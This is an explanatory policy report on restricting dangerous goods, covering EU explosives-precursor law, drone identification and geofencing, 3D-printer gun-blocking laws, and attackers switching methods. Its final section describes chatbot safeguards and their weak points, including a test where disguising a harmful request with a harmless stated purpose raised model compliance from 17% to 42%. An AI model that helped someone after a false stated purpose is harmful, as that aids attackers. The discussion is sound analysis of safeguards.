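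Attacks are too few for counts before and after the law to show reliably whether it worked. If the 11 bombings that Europol recorded for 2025 were the normal yearly average, a stricter law that prevented about a quarter of them would lower the average to roughly eight. But even without a change in the law, a year with eight or fewer bombings would occur by chance about 23% of the time. Real totals fluctuate more than this calculation assumes, since attacks often come in waves. Only some bombings involve the chemicals on the lists, which leaves even fewer cases to compare.

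The timing of the EU's rules also makes their effect hard to judge. The EU decided to tighten them after the deadly attacks of 2015 and 2016, and deaths would probably have fallen from those levels anyway as Islamic State lost territory and police broke up its networks. Later attacks don't prove critics' claim that the law failed, because nobody knows how many there would have been without it. Lone actors used no homemade bombs in the attacks they completed in 2025, but this could be because the controls worked or because the attackers simply preferred knives.

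Legislators set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for a full evaluation of the 2019 rules. The Commission was still working on it in November 2025, after a public consultation from March to June, and does not appear to have published the result. According to the European Commission's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*, the consultation covered the law's effectiveness, costs and effect on fundamental rights, as well as the threat from unlisted precursors. In its *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025), the Commission also promised to propose a revision of the law in 2026. No proposal seems to have appeared, so the 2019 rules remain in force.

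The Commission's list of national measures suggests that the evaluators should look at how well countries are applying the law. More than four years after the law began to apply, the list still had the note "No further information received" against seven countries, and four others were developing new legislation. Some of those countries may be applying the rules well. But sellers' ignorance and weak enforcement were among the reasons for replacing the old law, and a stricter text doesn't fix either problem.

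Evaluators could test enforcement directly by sending inspectors to buy restricted products without a licence and recording how often shops and websites refuse. Repeating these tests every year in each country would provide hundreds of observations, compared with a handful from attack statistics. The results would show whether the law makes these chemicals harder to get, but not how many attacks it prevents. If most sellers failed the test, though, the law would probably be preventing few attacks.

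## Limits built into drones, printers and connected devices

A device with a processor can keep applying a rule after it is sold. It can block a command, broadcast its identity to people nearby, or send a record of what it has done. A bottle of cleaner works the same way for everyone who opens it, so the law has to control it at the point of sale.

To refuse forbidden actions, a device needs information that distinguishes them from permitted ones before it acts. A hire scooter that slows down in a park needs only its position and a map. To identify itself, a device needs little more than a serial number, but someone has to receive the number and be able to link it to a person. To report, a device has to keep a record and send it to someone, or an investigator has to find the device later. Refusal can prevent harm without anyone's help, but identification and reports are useful only if people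 respond to them, often after the harm.

### Drones: tracing and stopping

Drone law relies mainly on identification. In the United States, owners register their drones with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), known as Remote ID, requires drones to broadcast their identity and position by radio, along with the position of the pilot or the take-off point. Pilots have had to comply since 16 September 2023. The FAA dropped a proposal for drones to also send this information over the internet, so only receivers within radio range can pick it up.

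The National Law Review's *New Drone Rule Requiring Remote Identification Taking Effect September 16* lists three ways pilots can comply with the FAA's Remote ID rule. They can buy a drone with the broadcast built in, add a broadcast module, or fly within sight at an FAA-recognised location. FLYING's *FAA's Remote ID Rule Takes Effect in September* adds that drones under 0.55 pounds (250 grams) are exempt when flown for recreation.

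The broadcast contains a number but no name. Anyone nearby can pick it up, but only the FAA can match the number to a registration, which it can share with the police. In *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), a federal appeals court rejected a drone pilot's argument that this amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant.

The EU's counterpart is a pair of 2019 regulations, 2019/945 on drones as products and 2019/947 on flying them. Operators must register if their drone weighs 250 grams or more, or if it carries a camera and isn't a toy, and they put the same registration number on all their drones. Since January 2024, new drones in most of the heavier classes have had to broadcast that number and the positions of the drone and pilot. They also need a *geo-awareness* function, which warns the pilot about restricted airspace but doesn't have to stop the flight.

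These systems are good at tracing people who try to obey the law, including those who make mistakes. On 9 January 2025, a hobbyist's drone hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. The authorities identified the pilot, who pleaded guilty to flying unsafely. Tracing him came too late to prevent the damage, but the prospect of being traced probably makes other hobbyists more careful.

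An attacker may not care about being traced. Even a perfect Remote ID broadcast leaves little time to act. A hobby drone flying at 15 metres a second covers a kilometre in 67 seconds, and in that time a guard would have to notice the signal, decide that the drone was a threat and respond. Remote ID also doesn't give guards the equipment or legal authority to bring a drone down. It can help guards at a stadium quickly rule out the television company's drones and concentrate on any they can't account for.

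Only a built-in block on where a drone can fly could stop a hostile one without anyone intervening. DJI, the Chinese company that is the largest maker of consumer drones, included such a block for about a decade. Fortune (2015) describes how this geofencing system compared the drone's GPS position with a map of no-fly zones and kept the drone out of them. Customers with verified accounts could unlock some zones, since a surveyor, for example, may have a good reason to fly near an airport.

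DJI removed this barrier in the United States on 13 January 2025, so pilots now get a warning and can carry on. The old no-fly zones covered places such as airports, nuclear power plants and wildfires, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. DJI (2025) says that these zones now appear in its apps as "Enhanced Warning Zones", based on official FAA data, and that it made similar changes in the EU the year before.

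DJI defends replacing the lock with a warning by arguing that the operator should bear final responsibility, as aviation law already provides. US law had never required the lock, and a private company's map can block lawful flights or miss new restrictions. But the warning prevents less than the lock did, especially when a pilot is reckless rather than merely ignorant. A voluntary limit is also fragile. DJI removed this one from drones people already owned by updating an app, and it did not need a regulator's approval.

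### Printers that would check the file

A no-fly zone depends only on the drone's position. American legislators now want 3D printers to distinguish gun parts from everything else, which is much harder.

Licensed gun dealers in the United States check their customers' backgrounds and sell guns with serial numbers. A gun made at home may have no serial number, and its maker may not have had a background check. Lieb (2026) reports in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns* that federal authorities were notified of nearly 27,500 privately made guns linked to crimes in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017. The count doesn't show how many of the guns were 3D-printed, so it is weak evidence for a law about printers.

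A New York bill of January 2025 would make sellers request a criminal-history check on anyone buying a 3D printer capable of producing gun parts, which could take 15 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York proposes background checks for 3D printer purchases*. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists what appears to be the same bill as back in committee in January 2026. The bill resembles Europe's licences for strong chemicals, but it covers a product that schools and toy-makers use.

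Washington State considered a limit on the machine and then chose a rule about conduct. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026) would have banned sales of printers without blocking features after 1 July 2027. It described three acceptable designs:

- The printer's own built-in software screens the movement instructions it receives.
- The printer accepts jobs from only one preparation program, which screens the design first.
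- The printer accepts jobs from several approved programs, each of which screens designs and carries a digital mark to prove its identity.

The bill required "a high degree of reliability" and resistance to a user with "significant technical skill", though it accepted that detection would not be perfect. It never got past committee, as Stevenson reports in *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*. On 24 March 2026, Governor Bob Ferguson instead signed House Bill 2320, which does not require detectors in printers. The Western Front's *New 3D-printed gun legislation may place restrictions on what users can print* (2026) explains that this law makes it illegal to make guns and gun parts with printers and similar machines without the proper permits.

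New York went further in its May 2026 budget. The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) bans the sale of any 3D printer without blocking technology, with an exception for licensed gunsmiths who hold a federal firearms licence and get the attorney general's approval. The ban has not started. Under the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), officials have 90 days to convene an expert group, which has a year to recommend standards. The state's criminal-justice agency then has nine months to make rules, and the ban begins a year after that. The process takes three years if everyone uses the full time. If the experts conclude that blocking isn't technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to make any rules until they conclude otherwise.

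California's law, AB 2047, depends on ASTM International, a private body that publishes technical standards for industry. The text on CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) requires the state's Department of Justice to check every three months, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard for technology that stops printers from making guns. If such a standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to publish its requirements, and a ban on selling printers that don't meet them starts a year later. A standard found in mid-2029 might not affect sales until mid-2032. If there is still no standard on 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking.

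| | New York | California | Washington (HB 2321) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in October 2026 | Law since May | Law since September | Failed in March |
| Who would set the requirements | State agency, advised by experts | Department of Justice, informed by an ASTM standard | Attorney general |
| Start of the sales ban | One year after the rules | One year after the requirements | July 2027, had it passed |
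| What could prevent the ban | Experts find blocking infeasible | ASTM publishes no suitable standard | |

*California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026), from the trade site 3DPrint.com, notes that the California law's central requirement may never take effect. Some accounts make the law sound more definite than it is. Everytown's *Leading the Way* (2026), a press release from the gun-control group that campaigned for the bill, describes it as requiring consumer printers to block attempts to print guns.

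#### Why shape is a poor guide

Many photocopiers block the copying of banknotes. The block works because central banks print a pattern on the notes that machines can detect, and because there are few designs to protect. Gun designs carry no such pattern, so a 3D printer would have to recognize them by shape.

The usual proposal is to compare each design with a library of known gun parts and reject close matches. New York has authorised its agency to build such a library, including scans of seized weapons. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops shape-matching software, told Lieb that geometric search is mature and "ready to be applied to this problem". He has a commercial interest, but companies do search large collections of parts by shape. It is harder to decide how close a match must be before a design is rejected.

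Invented numbers show the difficulty. Out of a million print jobs, let 100 be for gun parts.

| Setting | Gun parts blocked | Gun parts missed | Lawful jobs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only very close matches | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Looser matches | 95 | 5 | 10,000 |

The looser setting catches 35 more gun parts and blocks 9,900 more innocent jobs. Better software would improve both rows, but it couldn't remove the trade-off, because a part's purpose can't be determined from its shape alone. A length of tube may belong to a gun or a garden sprinkler. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, told Lieb that harmless pipes and even a wall hanger could resemble gun parts. Unlike a chemical seller, who can question a customer about a doubtful order, a printer can't evaluate a user's explanation of what a part is for.

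#### The arguments over printer laws

Gun-control advocates argue that printing gives guns to people who can't legally buy them, including children and people with felony convictions. According to Everytown, eleven states generally prohibit 3D-printed guns and six more require serial numbers, but police can enforce those laws only after somebody has made the gun. A printer that blocked the job would intervene before then, without requiring background checks on people who want to print toys.

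Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that the association supports the New York and California measures but that "it's not going to work", because criminals will find other ways. He called the legislation more of a political statement than anything else. EFF agrees that the technology can't do what New York wants and adds that the rules could make even second-hand sellers liable for out-of-date printers. Mir also warns that if printers send designs to an online AI service for checking, people will lose control over private and commercial work. The National Rifle Association objects on constitutional grounds and says such laws restrict only responsible people who follow them.

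The critics' argument about cost is stronger than their argument that blocking is futile. A detector that misses two in five gun parts still blocks the other three, and some of the people it stops will not try again. But the benefit would come slowly. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* points out that owners of existing printers don't have to change anything, and Decker estimates that more than three million printers already exist worldwide. California's definition is also narrow. It covers firearms and devices that convert them into machine guns, so it probably wouldn't cover an ammunition magazine like the one printed in the Tumbler Ridge case.

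### When an unfinished kit counts as a gun

Legislators who want a machine to recognise gun parts have to decide when a piece of plastic or metal becomes one. Courts have faced almost the same question about gun kits, which some people now assemble from printed parts. *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, in the Syracuse Law Review, reports police concern that people can print parts in bulk and sell them as kits.

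The Gun Control Act of 1968 defines a firearm as a weapon that uses an explosive to fire a projectile, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. The definition also covers the frame or receiver, the part that houses a gun's main mechanism. For years, companies sold kits of nearly finished gun parts without serial numbers or background checks, arguing that a kit was not yet a gun. In 2022, the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that treated some kits and some unfinished frames and receivers as firearms.

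The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* on 26 March 2025, by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that people often name an unfinished object after what it is meant to become, such as calling a flat-pack table a table before assembling it. The statute also counts a starter pistol as a weapon, although it can't fire a bullet until someone alters it, so Congress evidently didn't mean only finished guns. The Court found that one pistol kit, which a novice had completed in about 20 minutes with common tools, plainly qualified as a weapon.

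The challengers had attacked the whole rule before ATF applied it to any particular product, so the Court had to decide only whether the rule could lawfully cover at least some kits. A kit that needs many hours, special equipment and real expertise might fall outside the law, but the Court didn't say exactly where the boundary is. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, argued that the agency had read the words Congress chose too broadly. ATF could narrow its rule without contradicting the Court.

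This flexible test works because people apply it. A judge can consider the whole kit, the instructions, the advertising and the time the job takes. A printer receives the design for one part at a time and must accept or reject it within moments, without the advertising or any information about the user's other parts and tools. The ruling also concerns companies that sell kits. Federal law generally lets people make a gun for their own use, so whether someone may print one depends largely on state law.

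### Connected products and their owners

Laws on connected products mostly try to keep outsiders from taking control of them. In the UK, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its 2023 regulations have applied to consumer devices such as doorbells, speakers and smart plugs since 29 April 2024. Manufacturers may not ship devices that share one easily guessed default password. They must give people a way to report security flaws, and must state how long they will supply security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

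The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, when products will have to be secure in their default settings, protect against unauthorised access and receive security updates, normally for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72.

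These rules address a physical danger, because an outsider who controlled thousands of heaters or door locks could hurt people far away. An AI system acting without permission would face the same barriers. Repairing a flaw protects every device that receives the update.

The rules do almost nothing about an authorised user who means harm. An abusive partner who set up the heating, locks and cameras in a shared home can use them to frighten or control the other person. His commands all come from a valid account, so a device can comply fully with both laws and still carry them out. Safety law can limit some of the harm, for example by capping how hot a heater gets, because the device can measure temperature.

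### Commands without purposes

Like robots, drones, printers and appliances are general-purpose machines. The command they receive, such as a destination, a shape or a temperature, is often the same whether the purpose is innocent or violent. Built-in limits therefore work better when the danger lies in something measurable, such as speed or position, than when it depends on what a person intends to do next.

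Built-in limits are also harder to enforce against a machine's owner than against an outsider who has to defeat a password, because the owner already has the device, the account and as much time as they like. Manufacturers can make a printer's limits harder to remove, but this also makes the printer harder to repair, adapt and use for research. Stricter limits create these problems for every customer, though almost none of them want to hurt anybody.

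Supporters of built-in limits reply that a default can be useful without stopping everyone. Most people leave settings as they find them, and a refusal can stop someone who is careless, curious or acting on impulse. Limits also create evidence, since a person who ignored a warning can't easily claim not to have known the rule, and someone who deliberately disabled a safety feature will struggle to call the result an accident. Even if the limit itself failed, a flight record or a list of blocked jobs may help police.

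The reply is convincing for careless drone pilots, who are numerous and mostly want to stay out of trouble. It is less convincing for guns, because few people print a gun part by accident, and nobody can yet measure the effect of a sales ban that hasn't begun. California's legislators also gave up part of the evidential benefit. The Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* describes an earlier version that would have made it a crime to disable the blocking technology with intent to make guns. The final law contains no such offence, so if the ban takes effect, prosecutors will have to rely on existing state laws against making guns illegally.

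## Whether restricting goods works when attackers can switch

Licences for strong chemicals, no-fly maps and printers that check files each make one way of hurting people harder but leave others open. *Substitution* means switching to another material, device or method when the first is restricted. It is the main reason to doubt that controls on goods prevent violence, but critics often overestimate how easily attackers switch.

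### The argument against lists

A government that restricts goods has to anticipate every route to the harm, because an attacker needs only one that it missed. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), an expert committee's report for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how an attacker might respond to a control by choosing another precursor, using a commercial explosive instead of a homemade one, or switching from bombs to a different kind of attack. Restricting more precursors hinders only the first of these responses.

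The committee's historical example is Northern Ireland, where the authorities restricted individual chemicals in response to particular circumstances. The Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group, changed its tactics and kept causing as much damage.

One argument against a longer list is that each new entry burdens the people who use that product lawfully, while a determined attacker can still get round the list. The National Academies committee identified 28 precursors that deserved attention and warned that the lower-priority ones could become more important at any time. Even a list that covered all 28 would leave out kitchen knives and cars.

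### The argument for them

The attacker in that argument knows all the alternatives, has plenty of time and doesn't care which one he uses. Few real attackers are like this. Many have a particular kind of attack in mind, often one they have seen in the news, and may not have the skill for any other.

Aircraft hijackings provide some evidence that attackers imitate each other. *Testing a rational choice model*, by Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), found that hijackings became significantly more frequent after several attempts close together, but only if those attempts had succeeded. If people copy what works, a control that makes a method fail could discourage imitators as well as stop the original attacker. Some imitators would look for another method, but others would probably lose interest.

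The same study found that the policies it examined reduced non-terrorist hijackings but had no significant effect on terrorist ones, as we would expect if controls mostly stop less committed people. Passengers still benefit, because any hijacking endangers them whatever the motive, but the finding offers little reassurance about organised groups.

Supporters of restrictions also point out that switching takes time and exposes the attacker. He may have to learn a new technique, find another seller or ask someone for help. Since lone actors often reveal their plans months in advance, a delay gives relatives, friends and police more chances to notice.

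### What a restriction gains

*The Trade Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) explains that economists who model terrorism describe defensive measures as ways to raise the cost of an attack or lower its chance of success. An attacker who can choose will take the cheapest route. Restricting that route therefore raises the attacker's cost by at most the difference between it and the next-cheapest route, however severe the restriction is.

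Suppose an attacker could cause the same harm by three routes, which would take 10, 12 and 30 weeks of work. A restriction adds 20 weeks to any route it covers.

| Situation | Route A | Route B | Route C | Quickest | Weeks gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10 | 12 | 30 | 10 | |
| Restriction on A | 30 | 12 | 30 | 12 | 2 |
| Restriction on A and B | 30 | 32 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Restriction on A and B, and AI shortens C | 30 | 32 | 14 | 14 | 4 |

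Restricting A alone places a heavy burden on its lawful users and delays the attacker by only two weeks. Restricting B as well raises the delay to 20 weeks, so a partial list can achieve much less relative to its burden than a complete one. Critics may be right that a partial list achieved very little, but a longer list may still be effective.

In the last row, AI advice shortens C from 30 weeks to 14, so the delay gained by restricting A and B falls by four-fifths, from 20 weeks to 4. The quickest route without any restrictions still takes 10 weeks. A test of whether AI speeds up the attacker's favourite method would therefore find no effect, even though AI had made the controls much less effective. The government could restore the 20-week delay by restricting C too, but it would have to know about C and be willing to burden the people who use it.

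These results assume that the attacker knows every route and exactly how long each takes, cares only about time, can switch freely and never gives up. They also assume that the three routes are equally deadly and that a restriction delays everyone by the same amount. Relaxing these assumptions usually makes restrictions look more effective.

How long a restriction delays attackers depends most on whether they know another route. An attacker who knows only route A loses 20 weeks when the government restricts it, while one who also knows route B loses 2. If half of all attackers know only A, restricting it delays attackers by 11 weeks on average. If a chatbot tells most of that half about B, so that only one in ten of all attackers still knows only A, the average falls to 3.8 weeks. The chatbot reduces the delay just by mentioning an alternative, without making either route quicker. Sceptics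 usually dismiss this sort of help because the information was already public.

Switching also takes time. Someone who spends six weeks on A before discovering that he can't finish it, and then starts B from the beginning, needs 18 weeks in total, so the restriction delays him by eight weeks instead of two. An adviser who warned him at the start would spare him most of that delay.

Attackers also have limited patience. A 30-week route would stop someone who gives up after 25 weeks, but a 14-week route would not. Against this attacker, the four weeks in the last row of the table are worth almost nothing to the defender, while the 20 weeks in the row above would have prevented the attack.

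Finally, the replacement may be less deadly, in which case a restriction can save lives even if it delays no one. But an attacker's first choice is presumably the method that best serves his aims, which may not be the deadliest. An attacker who wants publicity may prefer a method that kills few people, and restricting the goods it requires could push him towards one that kills more.

### The chance of being noticed

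Time is only part of the cost of getting hold of restricted goods. If an attack needs five purchases and each has a 10% chance of being reported, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

A check that misses nine in ten hostile purchases would still flag about four in ten attackers who each make five purchases. Switching routes increases an attacker's risk of being reported because it adds purchases. Someone who abandons one route after three purchases and completes another that needs five has made eight, which raises the chance of a report to 57%.

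This calculation treats purchases as independent, which overstates the defender's chances, because different sellers tend to be suspicious of the same buyers. In the extreme case where one attacker in ten makes every seller suspicious and the rest make none suspicious, the overall chance of arousing suspicion stays at 10% no matter how many purchases each attacker makes. The true figure is presumably between 10% and 41%.

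Nearly all the people sellers report will be innocent, as with reports of suspicious chemical purchases. If 10 of 10 million buyers are hostile, a system that reports 90% of the hostile buyers and 0.1% of the others produces nine true reports and about 10,000 false ones. With the 41% detection rate from the previous example, it would produce about four true reports and still about 10,000 false ones.

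Reporting can still be useful with numbers like these, although people often conclude otherwise. If an initial check took two hours, 10,000 false reports would need about 20,000 hours, or roughly a dozen full-time staff, which a large country could afford. If the check cleared 99% of the innocent buyers and kept 90% of the hostile ones, investigators would be left with about eight attackers and 100 other people. They could manage that list, provided that the check used information other than the seller's impression, so that it didn't repeat the seller's mistakes.

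Refusing sales can also harm innocent customers. The National Academies committee warned that sellers with a right to refuse suspicious sales might act on their own biases and turn away legitimate customers. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be less tolerable if most of the 10,000 people wrongly flagged belonged to the same few minorities.

### What followed metal detectors

The best-known evidence on substitution comes from airports. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply over the next three years. Landes (1977), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976*, judged the screening highly effective but very expensive. He estimated that the added security cost $194 million from 1973 to 1976, or between $3.24 million and $9.25 million per hijacking deterred, excluding the cost of passengers' time. These figures imply that screening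 deterred between 21 and 60 hijackings.

Landes counted hijackings. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) examined what happened to other kinds of attack. They used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and vector autoregression, a method that models the number of attacks of each type from the past numbers of every type. This lets researchers trace how a measure against hijacking affects kidnapping, for example.

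They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased assassinations and other hostage-taking, including kidnappings. In the long run, fortifying embassies similarly led to fewer attacks in which terrorists seized a building and held hostages there, but more assassinations. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other logistically complex attacks replaced hijackings one for one.

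The example with three routes leaves out the danger that attackers may switch to more harmful attacks, so that harm rises even if the number of attacks doesn't. A hijacking can end with every passenger unharmed, for instance, while a successful assassination always kills someone. An article from the NSF, the US government's science-funding agency, reports Sandler's conclusion that attackers who turned from facilities to people may have caused fewer recorded incidents but more human harm.

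Later work supports substitution but doesn't settle how complete it was. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention methods, summarises a review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that pooled five studies of airport security. On average, hijackings fell by about six per unit of time and other attacks rose by about seven. The combined effect was not statistically significant. This is compatible with complete substitution, but also with a moderate fall or rise in total attacks that the data were too noisy to reveal. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are closer to repeated measurements of one episode than to five independent tests.

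*A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) examines terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before airports introduced metal detectors. These groups are useful for studying substitution because they had lost a method they used. Some alternative attacks, targets and weapons became more common, but in other cases the benefits of screening spread to things it wasn't designed to protect, which criminologists call a *diffusion of benefits*. Hsu and Apel describe displacement as "far from inevitable", citing a long tradition of research on ordinary crime.

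Enders and Sandler's result is therefore good evidence that a successful control can shift violence elsewhere, though not that it always does. It also concerns transnational terrorists, many of whom belonged to organisations with money, members and experience of several methods. A lone teenager who wants to copy one attack is much less able to switch methods. If AI advice made more methods available to such people, the metal-detector studies would be a better guide to their behaviour than they are now.

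### Drug makers and changing lists

Makers of illegal drugs have even more reason to switch than terrorists do. If the law restricts one ingredient, a maker who finds an unlisted substitute can stay in business until that chemical is listed too. In April 2026, the EU published controls on nine more drug precursors, according to its drugs agency (EUDA, 2026). Eight are linked to cathinones, a family of synthetic stimulants, and one to amphetamine.

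The additions fit the idea that drug makers move to unlisted chemicals, but they don't prove it. Illegal production was also growing, and that growth would probably have led to new controls even if no maker had changed ingredients. European authorities dismantled 53 cathinone production sites in 2023, according to EUDA.

Lists of controlled chemicals can be slow to change. EUDA assessed the chemicals in 2025, but the new EU-wide controls didn't begin to apply until 18 September 2026, so drug makers had at least eight months in which officials knew about the problem and those controls weren't yet in force. Part of that delay was a transition period to give lawful companies time to adapt. Faster changes would leave drug makers less time to get ahead of the controls, but would also make it harder for lawful companies to comply.

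The effect of such lists is also hard to determine. A draft assessment of the EU's planned overhaul of its drug-precursor laws estimated that precursors would become 60% less available for illegal manufacture. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2025), from the board that reviews these assessments, asked for a detailed justification of that figure. It also asked how reliably the draft could judge whether the measures were proportionate when their effect on health and crime was unclear. The final assessment may have answered these questions. Still, availability is an imperfect measure when drug makers can switch chemicals, because they could produce as many drugs as before from unlisted chemicals even if listed ones became much scarcer.

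Drug makers are an imperfect comparison for people planning an attack because they can spread the work and expense of a new method over years of production and learn from each failed batch. Someone planning a single attack has to take on all of that work and expense for one use. Twenty weeks of extra work might matter little to a criminal business but be enough to make a lone attacker quit. Lone attackers would therefore probably switch less readily than drug makers do, although drug makers may be a fair guide to armed groups that make weapons continuously.

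### Ban, licence or register

The National Academies committee considered how to design controls when attackers might respond to them. It recommended restricting several chemicals together instead of one at a time, which follows the same logic as restricting both routes A and B. It then compared three ways to control purchases by private customers: a ban, a licence that requires vetting, and a register that buyers sign after showing identification.

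| | Ban | Licence | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping chemicals from attackers | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Tracking suspicious purchases | Worst | Best | Middle |
| Lawful use lost | Most | Middle | Least |
| Public cost of running the system | Least | Most | Middle |

The committee ranked the controls by its own judgement of what they would allow officials to do, and it did not estimate how many bombings they would prevent. It gave only the order, so the gap between best and worst could be large or trivial. It found no option that was best overall.

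A ban produces the least information because it removes the private purchases that police might have learned from. The National Academies committee also thought that a ban might cause the most switching, since it gives attackers the strongest reason to try something else. More switching isn't necessarily a point against bans. In the example with three routes, an attacker switches because the control has made his preferred route too difficult, and a control too weak to make anyone switch achieves little. The loss of information is a stronger objection, because an attacker who reads about a ban and chooses another method may never come to the attention of the authorities, whereas applying for a licence would have given them his name.

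Preliminary evidence on the EU's first precursor law was mildly encouraging. The National Academies report says the controls seemed to have reduced the amount of precursors on the market and made suspicious incidents easier to investigate, with some harm to industry and users. But these results don't show what would-be bombers did next. The report lists two questions for further research: how much difficulty makes a terrorist shift to another material or tactic, and whether the new one is more or less dangerous.

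Its final advice was that restrictions may keep helping as terrorists' tactics change, "but only if policy can change, too". Jackson (2009), in *Technology Strategies for Homeland Security*, similarly describes terrorists and security forces as adapting to each other, so a defensive measure can lose its value over time. AI advice could help attackers adapt faster, because a person can ask for alternative goods in an afternoon, while legislators take months or years to restrict one. Officials can use the same software to look for gaps in their lists, but closing a gap takes longer than finding it.

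### Rules that don't depend on a list of names

A law can restrict a whole class of chemicals in one entry. This works well if the attacker's next-best option is a close relative of the first, because one rule covers both, but it doesn't stop a switch to a different kind of weapon. Class rules are also harder to follow, since a shop can look up a name more easily than it can decide whether a product belongs to a chemical family. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US policy organisation, notes that entries covering whole families make it harder to certify compliance. It describes software that would convert a product's chemical name into a structure and check it against the lists.

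Quantity limits restrict ordinary customers less, because most of them buy small amounts. The United States limits purchases of cold remedies in this way. Such limits are best suited to harms that need a lot of material. The National Academies committee criticised US policy for concentrating on large vehicle bombs when smaller devices carried by a person account for a substantial share of attacks. A limit low enough to affect these smaller devices would inconvenience many more people.

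In some cases, manufacturers could replace a dangerous ingredient with a harmless one. Customers would still have a product that works as well, and shops would not need to make checks. But someone has to pay for the research, and the committee cautioned that replacement may be impossible when the same property makes a chemical both useful and dangerous.

Watching for suspicious behaviour can still work when an attacker switches products. A shop assistant who notices that a customer is evasive can report him whatever he is buying, including a product that nobody thought to list. But some signs appear only in person, so online sellers miss them. Reports about behaviour also leave more room for prejudice than a rule about concentration, and they produce the false alarms described above. They are most useful when police can combine them with other evidence, such as a threat that a relative has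 reported.

Protecting places and people works, to some extent, whatever goods an attacker chooses. A row of steel posts stops a hired van and a stolen lorry equally well, and a metal detector finds a knife whether its owner got the idea from a chatbot or a film. Neither measure requires the government to predict what someone will buy or to restrict sales. For simple attacks with knives and vehicles, which no sales law can realistically prevent, such protection is more promising than any list of restricted goods.

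Protecting places has the same weakness as restricting a list of goods, though, because attackers can change targets as well as weapons. When metal detectors were installed and embassies were fortified, attackers responded partly by going after people elsewhere. Protection is also expensive to extend, since a country has far more crowded streets than airports. A barrier's value still depends on how much worse the attacker's next-best option is. Posts around a busy market achieve very little if the street beside it is just as crowded and open to traffic, and much more if the only places left to attack are nearly empty.

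## Safeguards in AI systems and how they perform in tests

Licences, built-in limits and steel posts take effect only after an attacker has chosen a method. A chatbot company can act earlier, while the person is still asking questions, through *safeguards*, which are an AI developer's measures to prevent harmful use. In principle, safeguards avoid the main weakness of lists, because a model trained not to help people kill can refuse to help with any material, including one that no legislator has thought of. But the model has to detect that the person wants to kill, and questions about everyday goods rarely reveal that.

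### What developers can do

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. Many also run filters, separate programs that check the user's message or the model's answer and can block either. A company can also monitor an account's conversations over several weeks for patterns that no single message shows, then suspend the account or tell the police. An earlier report by GAO, the US congressional audit agency, describes one developer that collects information from users who break its policies and restricts their access. Developers also have specialists attack their products to find weaknesses, which the industry calls red-teaming.

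Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, told GAO that it assumes any single protection can fail and therefore uses several layers, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Suppose that refusal training misses one harmful request in ten, a filter misses a fifth of those, and monitoring misses half of what remains. If the failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

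0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01

If the layers failed independently, one request in a hundred would get through. But the failures probably aren't independent, because a request that looks innocent enough to get past the model will often get past the filter and a human reviewer too. In the worst case, every request that got past the model would also get past the other layers, and one in ten would still get through.

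### Innocent questions and hidden intent

A strict filter on questions about dangerous pathogens inconveniences few people, because few chatbot users have a reason to ask them. Questions about everyday goods are harder to filter. People ask why a printed part keeps cracking, how to store garden chemicals, or how long a drone can stay in the air, and an attacker might ask the same questions in the same words. A chatbot that refused them all would be useless to hobbyists and could endanger people who need to know which household products to keep apart.

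Developers therefore rely on context. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its public guidelines for model behavior, models should refuse "when the available context indicates illicit intent", even if the same information would be fine in another conversation. The rule is sensible, but the user supplies most of the context. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology, said in a GAO video interview reported by FedScoop that working out the reason behind a question "is currently beyond this technology".

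When testers at Tech Against Terrorism changed only the stated purpose of a request, from harmful to harmless, the share of requests that models complied with rose from 17% to 42%. Adam Hadley, the organisation's director, thinks this points to a structural weakness in how developers build safeguards. He may be right, but a model that ignored stated purposes would have to either refuse honest safety inspectors or help people who openly say they want to kill. Sellers of restricted chemicals also ask professional customers what a purchase is for, and some customers presumably lie.

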